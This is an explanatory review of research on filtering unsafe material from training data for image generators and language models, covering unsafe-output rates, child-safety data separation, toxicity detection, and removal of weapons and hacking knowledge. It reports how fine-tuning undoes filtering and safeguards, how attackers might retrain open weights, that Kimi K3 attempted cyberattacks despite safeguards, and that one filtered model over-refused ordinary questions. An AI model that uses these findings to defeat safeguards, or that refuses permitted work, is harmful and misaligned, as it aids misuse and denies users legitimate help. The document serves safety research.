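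The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, the models trained on 8 million and 1 million images produced unsafe output at similar rates, and chance could explain the difference. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The model trained on 100,000 images fits this pattern less well, but it also produced less varied pictures, which suggests that it had too little training data.

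When training time is fixed, a model trained on data with a higher share of unsafe images also sees more of them, so share and exposure rise together. To separate the two, the team trained another model for twice as long on data with a 0.6% unsafe share. This doubled its exposure, but its unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share to 1.2% without extra training added 1.6 percentage points. The longer training was a single run, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

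As the share of unsafe images in the training data grows, unsafe output rises steeply at first and then levels off. Going from 5% to 9.6% contamination added less than a percentage point. A curve fitted to the results flattens out at about 27% and reaches half of its total rise at a contamination rate of 1.2%. On that curve, a model trained on a dataset with 0.1% unsafe images would produce only about half a percentage point more unsafe output than one trained on a clean dataset. Except in the case of CSAM, a developer therefore gains most by reducing a contamination rate of 1% or 2% to a small fraction of a percent, and gains little from removing the last few unsafe images.

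Friedrich and colleagues also infer from the curve that uncurated web data is already at the halfway point. But the 1.2% figure describes AI-generated pictures, so it doesn't establish the web's contamination rate.

### The "17-fold amplification"

The researchers divide the 20.6% of unsafe output by the 1.2% of unsafe training images and describe the result as a 17-fold amplification. The division is correct, but it credits the unsafe images with output that they didn't cause. The model trained on no unsafe images still had a rate of 16.6%, and the same calculation would make its amplification infinite. The contribution of the unsafe images is the difference between the two models:

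20.6% − 16.6% = 4.0 percentage points

Removing the unsafe images therefore eliminated about a fifth of the unsafe output. The other four-fifths had a different cause.

The figure of 17 also depends on the prompts, 90% of which were adversarial. With ordinary prompts, there was no amplification. Between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures were unsafe, and the rate had no clear relation to the share of unsafe images in the training data. The model trained on 1.2% unsafe images produced 0.9% unsafe pictures, and the one trained on none produced 1.2%. The researchers regard differences of this size as noise from the classifier.

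If 1 in 100 requests to a real service were adversarial, 10,000 requests would include 100 adversarial ones. Those 100 would produce about 23 unsafe pictures from the unfiltered model and about 18 from the filtered one.

The paper also reports that filtering removed about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts, based on a drop in the rate from 28.2% to 18.3%. The 28.2% is the rate for a dataset in which the team had raised the unsafe share to 5% by adding duplicates. The rate for the original data was 22.8%, so filtering that data reduced the rate by 20%.

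The 4-point effect looks reliable. The team retrained both models with different random seeds, and the average rate was 17.7% for the filtered model and 21.8% for the unfiltered one. The filtered model's rate varied much more, from 11.4% to 20.1%, but its highest rate was still below the unfiltered model's lowest, 20.6%. The first row and first column of the published results contain the same figures, which may be a copying mistake. The gap was also about 4 points in a separate repeat with two seeds, and 3.4 points in a model three times as large.

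### Why safe training images still lead to unsafe pictures

The remaining 16.6% may come from unsafe images that the filter missed. To test this, the researchers discarded every image that any of the four judges considered unsafe, which removed 14.7% of the images LlavaGuard had passed. Unsafe output fell only to 13.6%, and some of that fall could come from other changes in the data. With two datasets of equal size, about 769,000 images each, the stricter filter lowered the rate from 15.3% to 13.8%. Missed images therefore explain perhaps 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

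Another possibility is that AI-generated training pictures are unusual in some way. The team trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs from the MONET dataset, again keeping only those that LlavaGuard rated safe. The rate rose to 23.1%. The photographs differ from the generated pictures in subject and style, and the experiment doesn't show which difference raised the rate. The team didn't train a matching model on unfiltered photographs, so the 4-point benefit of filtering was measured only on AI-generated data and could be larger or smaller for real photographs.

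The text encoder, which interprets the prompt, is another source of unsafe output. Its developers train it beforehand on separate data, and it stays fixed while the generator learns. Filtering the generator's training images therefore doesn't affect what the encoder has learned about words for sex or violence.

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) describe an encoder trained to ignore unsafe content. They created unsafe versions of ordinary captions and pictures, then retrained CLIP to represent each unsafe version much like the safe original. A caption about a stabbing in a kitchen, for example, should be represented much like one about people in a kitchen. When the team put this encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of unsafe pictures generated from a set of user-written prompts fell from 35.7% to 22.2%.

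Friedrich and colleagues trained their generator with three encoders, on both filtered and unfiltered data.

| Text encoder | Unsafe output, unfiltered data | Unsafe output, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (default) | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

Changing the encoder from T5-Gemma to Safe-CLIP had a larger effect than filtering the images. Part of that effect came from switching to CLIP, so the fairest measure of the safety training is the difference between CLIP and Safe-CLIP, which is about 5 points. Filtering lowered the rate by a further 3.4 to 4 points with each encoder, so a developer who does both gets most of the benefit of each. A score that predicts which pictures people will like was lower with both versions of CLIP than with T5-Gemma, but the safety training made almost no difference to it.

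Filtering the encoder's own training data may be less effective than this kind of retraining. Poppi and colleagues compared an existing CLIP model trained on DataComp's NSFW-filtered data with the original CLIP and Safe-CLIP. For each unsafe description, the models picked the best match from a mix of ordinary and nude pictures. The DataComp model chose a nude picture 55.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the original CLIP and 8.4% for Safe-CLIP. The DataComp model also differed from the original in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

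Even with Safe-CLIP and filtered data, almost one in ten generated pictures was unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues think the generator combines things it has learned from harmless images. A model trained on pictures of kitchen knives, people lying down and red paint has learned most of the elements of a murder scene. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it mainly by ruling out others and didn't demonstrate it directly.

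The same prompt could produce both safe and unsafe pictures. The team used the filtered model to generate 16 pictures from each of 256 prompts. For 57% of the prompts, all 16 pictures were safe, and for 2%, all were unsafe. The remaining 40% or so produced a mix. A developer who generates only one picture per prompt will miss many prompts that can produce unsafe pictures.

Mistakes by the judge, LlavaGuard, probably also explain some of the remaining unsafe output. A quarter of the way through training, when the pictures were still poor, LlavaGuard rated 33.5% of the filtered model's output unsafe, almost the same as for the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images. The rate then halved as training continued. In another of the team's tests, a model began producing damaged pictures, and LlavaGuard flagged these too. Some of the 16.6% may therefore be malformed but harmless images. To estimate how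 many, people would need to check a sample of the flagged pictures.

### Nudity responds to filtering, but hate hardly does

The benefit of filtering varied greatly by category. The table shows the share of all generated pictures that LlavaGuard put in each category.

| Category | Share of original unsafe images | Output at 0% | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
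| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Filtering the original data reduced nudity by about 40% but didn't reduce hateful images at all. Weapons and drugs made up the largest group of unsafe images, yet removing them lowered the output by less than a point.

The researchers think this is because a model has to be trained on pictures of naked bodies to draw them well, whereas hateful pictures often combine ordinary things in an offensive way. A picture of a man kneeling in front of a laughing crowd can be humiliating even though the man, the crowd and the pose are all harmless. The model can still learn each of these parts after hateful images are removed from its training data.

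A simpler explanation is that the original data contained only about 3,000 hateful images to remove. The 5% dataset allows a rough check, because it repeated each hateful image about 12 times. Hateful images made up about 0.5% of that dataset and added 0.4 points to the output in their category. Nude images made up only about 0.3% of the original data but added 1.8 points. The model's output therefore does seem to respond more strongly to nudity, though the comparison is inexact because repeats teach a model less than new examples do.

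Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The overall rate of unsafe output rose by about 6 points a year. Hate and self-harm increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. Filtering for sexual content and little else would produce this pattern. But newer models also produce more realistic images and follow prompts more closely, which would raise the rates even if developers filtered as carefully as before.

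Strict filtering is therefore easier to justify for nudity and sexual content than for hate. To reduce hateful pictures, a developer would do better to check users' requests and the finished images, or to change the text encoder.

### The effect on picture quality

Filtering caused no measurable loss of quality in this experiment. The main score, which measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real photographs (lower is better), was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one. Scores for matching the prompt and for predicted human preference also stayed about the same.

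Other researchers still treat a loss of quality as a known drawback. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from trained generators, argues that filtering often means discarding vast amounts of data, which makes pictures worse and still fails to remove the target completely. The two positions are compatible because filters differ in strictness. The filter in *No Safe Dose* removed about 1.2% of images, while the one for Stable Diffusion 2.0 was strict enough to leave too few images of people, and users noticed. Overall quality scores can also miss the loss of a single subject, so the *No Safe Dose* result doesn't show that its filter left every subject intact.

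Removing a concept from an image generator after training isn't an easy substitute for filtering. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* tested standard removal methods and found that the targeted concept still appeared in nearly 1,000 of 4,000 pictures.

### Further training wears away the benefit

Most developers train a generator further before release, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues tested how this affects safety by fine-tuning their models on a public set of this kind. All four judges had rated every picture in the set safe.

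| Unsafe share of original training data | Unsafe output before fine-tuning | Unsafe output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Every model became less safe after fine-tuning, and of these four, the one trained on clean data changed the most. Its safety advantage over the model trained on the original data shrank from 4 points to 1.3, and it ended up about as unsafe as the 5% model had been before fine-tuning.

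The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing what the prompts described, including the unsafe parts. If so, the new pictures made existing abilities easier to use rather than teaching the models anything harmful. Safe-CLIP's advantage lasted better. In a separate test on filtered data, the rate rose from 9.2% to 18.6% for the model with Safe-CLIP and from 15.8% to 24.5% for the one with the default encoder, leaving a gap of about 6 points.

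*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) found a similar effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, another open-weight generator. Fine-tuning partly undid earlier edits meant to stop the models from producing unsafe content. In one test, 12 of 43 pictures that raters had considered safe moved to another category. The sample is small, but the two studies suggest that developers should retest a generator after every round of training, even when the new data is harmless.

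### Why child-safety groups want to separate children from adult content

A model's ability to combine concepts matters most for child sexual abuse material. Hash lists can keep known abuse images out of the training data, but a model that has learned about children from family photographs and about sex from adult pornography may be able to combine the two without having seen one.

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human, recommends that developers of open-source generators do their best not to train a model on both pictures of children and adult sexual content. They can comply by removing either one. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) names ten companies in the initiative, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*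 commits the company to keeping the two kinds of material apart when training its image, video and audio generators.

The case for acting before release rests on the harm that generated abuse images do. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, point out that the images can depict real children, including survivors of earlier abuse, and that offenders use them for blackmail. The images also make it harder for police to tell which pictures show a child who needs rescuing. Actionable reports of such material to the Internet Watch Foundation rose by 380% in 2024. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has released them, and the choice of training data is one of the few safeguards that remain part of the model.

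Thorn expects the separation to have a "significant" effect, making deliberate misuse harder, even for someone who fine-tunes the model, and preventing a model from producing abuse images in response to an innocent prompt. Thorn also acknowledges that removing too much data could weaken a model's other abilities. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a progress report, repeats that removing known abuse material isn't enough, and adds that ordinary adult-content filters can miss such material. It also states that leading AI companies had filtered multiple training datasets for abusive material, but this claim relies partly on information from the companies that Thorn didn't verify.

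### Testing the measure with a harmless stand-in

When Creţu and colleagues began their study, nobody had tested whether removing images of children from the training data would prevent a model from producing abuse images. The team removed these images rather than adult content because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Removing all images of people would be more thorough. OpenAI's researchers trained a version of GLIDE without them and couldn't get it to produce people, but few users would want such a generator.

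Creating abuse images for research would be illegal and unethical, so the team used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. The filter removed children from the data but kept glasses, as a real filter of this kind would keep adult content. If a filtered model could still produce a child wearing glasses, it had combined the two concepts despite the filter.

The first difficulty was filtering accurately. The team compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in images and captions. The best found 93.9% of the pictures of children in its test sample, but also flagged 35% of the pictures without any. In CC3M, one of the study's two training sets, about 7% of the images show children, but the filter removed 27%, so roughly three-quarters of the images it removed didn't show a child. It still missed an estimated 9,800 pictures of children.

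On the larger LAION-Face dataset, the most accurate method would have taken an estimated 11,920 days (about 33 years) to run, so the team used a faster one that found 87% of the children and missed about 519,000. In a dataset of billions of images, even a filter that found 94% of the children would leave millions of pictures of them.

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) gives some idea of how much these misses matter, estimating that a generator needs 200 to 600 training images to imitate a particular face or art style. If a dataset contains more than 10,000 pictures of a subject, a filter with 94% recall would leave more than 600 of them. Web-scale datasets contain far more than 10,000 pictures of children, though the comparison is only approximate because learning a broad category such as children differs from learning one face.

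### Limited protection for closed models, none for open-weight ones

To measure how much protection filtering gave, Creţu and colleagues had people look at the generated pictures and say whether they showed a child wearing glasses. They then calculated how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of getting at least one. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

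1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but a user still needed no more than 12 attempts, which means that more than a fifth of attempts succeeded. Raters thought the children in the filtered models' images looked at least six years older on average. The researchers describe filtering as limited protection for closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the provider's service.

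The delay may help a provider more than the study suggests, because closed services usually also check requests and finished pictures, and several suspicious requests in a row could alert the provider. The study tested filtering alone, so it can't show how well these measures work together.

The researchers found that filtering did not protect open-weight models. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and after such training the filtered models produced the stand-in about as easily as the unfiltered ones.

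Better detection wouldn't solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the team tested an existing generator on a cartoon character that first appeared after the generator's training had ended. The generator couldn't produce the character from any description the team tried. After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, it could produce the character and combine it with glasses. A perfect filter might therefore work well in a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, but it would still fail in an open-weight one.

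These results come from fairly small models and a test much simpler than generating abuse images. The researchers acknowledge that a model's ability to put glasses on a child may not match its ability to produce such images. They also expect larger models to combine concepts more easily, and larger datasets to contain more images of children that the filter misses. Both would make filtering less effective in commercial generators than it was in the study.

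Ó Ciardha and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can undo careful data selection, but they still support such selection, citing evidence that it can make models harder to tamper with. That evidence comes from language models, and the image study found no such resistance. Thorn also argues for data selection as a way to prevent accidental output. Creţu and colleagues didn't test this, because their prompts deliberately asked for the stand-in. *No Safe Dose* doesn't provide evidence on it either, because its researchers excluded illegal material and unsafe output from ordinary prompts was too rare to show any benefit from filtering.

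### Side effects on mothers, women and playgrounds

Removing children also affected pictures that users might legitimately want. On both datasets, the filter made mothers look older. On LAION-Face, it made playgrounds harder to generate, and the prompts "mother" and "woman" produced more paintings and other artwork and fewer photographs. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they didn't measure this.

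After filtering, the models had no more difficulty producing a woman, and in some cases they produced a mother more easily. The researchers suggest this is because fewer pictures of mothers in the filtered data also contained children, which gave the model a simpler subject to learn. Switching to a more precise detector ended the shift towards artwork for "woman" on LAION-Face but caused one for "mother" on CC3M.

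DALL·E 2's filters for sex and violence caused a similar shift by removing more pictures of women than of men. Separating children from adult content therefore has drawbacks whichever one a developer removes. A company that illustrates schoolbooks needs pictures of children but not sexual content, so it should remove the sexual content. A generator can still produce nudity after its training data has been filtered for it, though. In *No Safe Dose*, LlavaGuard classified 2.7% of the pictures from the model trained on filtered data as nudity.

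## What filtering does to models that must recognise or discuss the removed material

Removing nudity from training data can usefully make an image generator worse at drawing it, but a similar weakness would be a serious fault in a model that has to find nudity in users' uploads. Companies often build moderation, search, recommendation and chat tools on one base model, so a filter chosen for one of these products can make another perform worse.

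### Filtered training, unfiltered use

Users may still upload or ask about the kinds of material that a developer removed before training. In the Bluesky audit, 2.7% of randomly chosen posts were harmful. A moderation model on that platform would need to recognise such posts, even though a strict filter would have removed most posts like them from its training data.

A model tends to treat an unfamiliar kind of image like the most similar kind in its training data. If a filter has removed every photograph of self-inflicted cuts, for example, the model might group a new one with pictures of tattoos. A moderation tool could then approve the photograph, a search engine could show it to someone looking for tattoo designs, and a chatbot could compliment the user on it.

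The clearest way to measure this problem would be to train two vision-language models on the same data, filtered for only one of them, and compare how well they recognise the removed material. No such experiment seems to have been published for any vision-language model, including those that platforms use. The nearest evidence is a test by Poppi and colleagues, in which a CLIP model trained on NSFW-filtered data matched unsafe descriptions with nude pictures almost as often as the original CLIP did. This is a good result for a moderation tool because it suggests that the filter did little harm to recognition, but the two models differed in other ways and the filter may have missed many nude pictures.

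Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to ignore unsafe content, rarely chose a nude picture, so a moderator searching for nude pictures with it would usually get something else. This kind of retraining can also damage unrelated abilities. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeR-CLIP* that it often makes CLIP-type models much worse at handling new data, because it forces each unsafe concept towards a single preselected safe target. Their own method disturbs the model less by moving each concept to its closest safe alternative. It still teaches the model to confuse unsafe pictures with safe ones, so it suits image generators better than moderation tools.

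### Toxicity filters make toxicity harder to detect

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. To filter for toxicity, they used the Perspective API, a public tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, profanity and similar content, and removed documents that scored above one of five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

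The most heavily filtered models produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. The model trained with the inverse filter was the best at identifying it on every test set. The researchers fine-tuned the models before each test on labelled examples from the same source as the test, but this did not fully make up for what the filter had removed. A company that filters its base model's training data strictly and plans to teach the model moderation afterwards may face the same problem.

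The filters also affected how well models answered questions unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the average change on question-answering tests for models trained on C4, a collection of English web pages.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
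| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The researchers point out that the stricter filters also left less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter removed more text than the 0.9 filter, yet scores went up. One reason may be that toxic documents were longer than average and, by the researchers' measure, better written. Many came from books, which contain strong language and sex as well as careful prose.

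In the same study, removing books from the Pile, a second text collection, reduced toxic output by 6.2% and the ability to identify toxicity by 1.3%. On one test of offensive posts, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.9%. On a platform that checks 1 million posts a day, that drop of 0.8 percentage points would mean 8,000 more mistakes daily.

Longpre and colleagues used the Perspective API both to choose which documents to remove and to score the models' output. Some of the fall in toxic output may therefore be specific to what the API scores as toxic. The toxicity detection tests used labels from other sources, so they don't have this weakness.

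### Toxic data can make correction easier

Most companies train a base model further to behave well before releasing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, therefore looked at toxicity both before and after correction. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. These posts made up 0 to 25% of the data, and the team trained two models for each mix.

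One of their correction methods, steering, works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers look for a direction in these numbers that separates toxic text from harmless text, then push the activations away from the toxic side while the model is writing. This works badly if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something useful, because the push disturbs both. The paper measures the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

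Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to every other, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as its share of the training data grew. The researchers expected toxicity to behave the same way in a language model, so that seeing more of it would make it easier to suppress.

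The results mostly agreed with this. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups.

| Correction | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction in the table. The benefit was tiny with ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, which left the scores at 39.3 and 37.6. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then shrank.

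Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, especially the one trained with 4chan data. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, which did about equal damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, which a company would be more likely to use, the 4chan model was less toxic on both.

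The team also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study by Li and colleagues shows that a developer who judges a filter only by the base model's output can choose the wrong filter. But the results aren't a reason to stop filtering. Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to a clean dataset, so the models with toxic data also saw more text in total. Web filters also remove much more varied material, including pornography and spam.

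### When to introduce harmful material

Sam and colleagues tested a compromise in which models train on harmful material only after it has been rewritten with context, turned into refusals, or marked with a warning tag. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model's training data included this treated material from the start. Two others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of training, and a fourth trained only on safe pages throughout.

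The best time to introduce the treated material depended on how the finished model would generate text. With ordinary generation, models complied least often with harmful requests when training began on safe pages and the treated material was introduced after 20% or 60% of training. After further training on maths problems, introducing it at about 20% gave the best protection. But when a program discarded continuations likely to lead to the warning tag, introducing it from the beginning worked best.

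An early start also helped with recognition. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated safe pages from unsafe ones most accurately when the model had seen treated material from the beginning, especially with tags. A developer who wants a model to recognise harmful material should therefore include it, labelled, from the start. For a chatbot that generates text in the ordinary way, a short period of safe-only training may be better.

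Models that started later were also trained on less treated material, so the experiment changed timing and quantity together. Quantity alone doesn't explain the results, because the models trained on the most treated material weren't consistently the safest. The researchers suggest that a model may need to learn basic language and facts before it can benefit from warnings, but they didn't test this.

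Li and colleagues used untreated abusive text and Sam and colleagues used treated pages, but both found that removing all harmful text could make a model harder to control. Both studied a model's behaviour, and the results differ when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something.

### Removing knowledge of dangerous subjects

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how the company trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. On multiple-choice questions about the dangerous subjects, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about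 a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The filtered model was not significantly worse than the unfiltered one at general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or code. Results for maths were too noisy to interpret. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject to begin with, so the experiment does not show how much knowledge a filter would remove from a more capable model.

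The team had no labelled documents, so it compared filters on documents that a language model had written. The most accurate filter was a large model following written instructions. It was too expensive to run on everything, so the team used it to double-check what a smaller, specially trained classifier had flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. The researchers suspect this is because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

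O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a larger experiment on filtering out biology that could be misused. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, and these documents made up 8.4% of the main training data. A milder version ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

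Measuring what the models had learned was difficult because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test would get 46% right. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that hid the list of options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their performance on subjects outside biology did not measurably decline.

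The team then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still had much less of it than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, and can fail even when no one is trying to remove them. When the team trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, a leading safeguard of this kind soon stopped working, while the filtered models gained none of the missing knowledge.

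Such an attack takes little computation, about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part is obtaining good text to train on. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, had cost its makers over $200,000, even though the material was fairly harmless.

The filtered models could still find an answer in a passage that the researchers put in the prompt. An attacker with a search tool could exploit this, but a company could also train its assistant without a sensitive subject and connect it to a database on that subject only for users it trusts. No combination of safeguards in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

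### Removing words instead of whole documents

A document filter that finds two paragraphs of medical advice in a long article about gardening must delete or keep the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge such as biology. One version left the medical tokens in the model's input but didn't train the model to predict them. The other also replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

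Removing individual tokens damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. It also suppressed medical knowledge far more thoroughly. With tokens replaced, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, it did no better than one trained with about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably change.

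The study also tested whether a model can recognise and refuse a subject it never learned. The researchers trained each model to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with blank markers refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't start refusing ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

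Rathi and Radford think the first model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to refuse a whole subject but not to make finer distinctions. In their tests, the filtered models struggled to separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease. If image models behave the same way, one trained without any nudity might detect that a nude picture is unusual but have trouble telling pornography from a medical photograph, which a moderation tool needs to do.

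### How long the removal lasts

Studies disagree about how hard it is to undo filtering with later training. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a standard method for suppressing knowledge in a finished model. To restore medical ability in their largest model, an attacker needed 13 times as much text after token replacement as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reports a much larger advantage for document filtering, but the results aren't directly comparable because it used a larger model and a narrower subject, and measured correct answers rather than how well the model predicted text.

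*DETER*, which combines filtering with training against the removed medical knowledge, made the removal harder to reverse. To make a 1-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also did more damage to knowledge the researchers wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

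Filtering may be easier to reverse in other kinds of model than in text models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studied models trained on protein sequences, found that an attacker could reverse the filtering with fairly few resources, and it recommends controlling access to models and data as well. Creţu and colleagues also found that retraining quickly undid the filtering in the image generators they tested. A developer therefore can't assume that the strong results from text models apply to an open-weight vision-language model.

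### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot used data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model far larger than those in the experiments. The model is in the class with about 3 trillion parameters, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot removed cyberattack material from both the training text and the practice tasks that the model learns from by trial and error, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The company wanted to keep the model's general programming skill without adding to what freely available models can do in an attack.

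It had good reason not to rely on refusals. NIST, the US standards agency, published British and American government tests in which the previous model, Kimi K3, attempted cyberattacks despite its safeguards.

Moonshot's test asked models to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
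|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of hacking tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still scored 47.7 percentage points higher than its predecessor, K3. Without the removal, the gain would have been 57.2 points, so the removal reduced it by about a sixth.

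One likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot deliberately kept that skill. K3.1 Pro was also made by training K3 much further, so if the removal covered only the later training, the model would have kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that Moonshot met its narrower aim of keeping the model below the strongest open-weight model on this test.

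### Why knowledge is easier to remove than attitudes

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts because only a small set of documents contains them. Suppose 2,000 web pages explain a laboratory technique and a filter removes 95% of them. The remaining 100 pages may be too few for a model to learn the technique well, and the rest of the data won't contain the missing details.

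A model can learn contempt from many kinds of text, including novels, political arguments and restaurant reviews, and the words in an insult are mostly ordinary ones. It can also learn to do whatever the user asks from ordinary helpful text, since nearly all of it shows someone answering a question. Deleting the worst pages leaves the model able to learn both behaviours and removes examples that could have taught it what to avoid.

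The team found some support for this in the models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered harmful text in general. These models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing several bad examples could still make them misbehave. Friedrich and colleagues similarly found that filtering in image generators reduced nudity but hardly affected hateful pictures.

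This explanation is still a hypothesis. The studies of knowledge and attitudes used different filters, models and tests, so something other than content type could account for the difference. A better test would remove a subject and an attitude from the same dataset, in equal amounts, and compare the results. Hacking also doesn't fit neatly into either type, because it combines specific facts with a general skill.

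### Choosing by intended use

Deleting whole items suits a model whose legitimate uses don't require them, especially an open-weight one. If the subject overlaps with a useful one, as dangerous biology does with medicine, removing individual tokens instead should preserve more of the useful material.

For an assistant that has to discuss sexual health or war crimes, keeping legal material with tags, or rewriting harmful text to add context, works better than removing it. If the company will use the tags to control the model's output, they should be in the data from the start of training. Controlling output this way works only if the company also controls every prompt. Search and recommendation models also need tagged examples, because they have to recognise an item to keep it away from users who don't want it.

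A moderation model needs the removed items most, and training it separately keeps them out of the company's other products. People need to relabel a sample of these items, because many may be acceptable and a model trained to treat them all as violations would learn to repeat the filter's mistakes. The training set should also include acceptable images that resemble violations. It needs violations from user reports and random checks too, because the removed items include only what the old filter caught.

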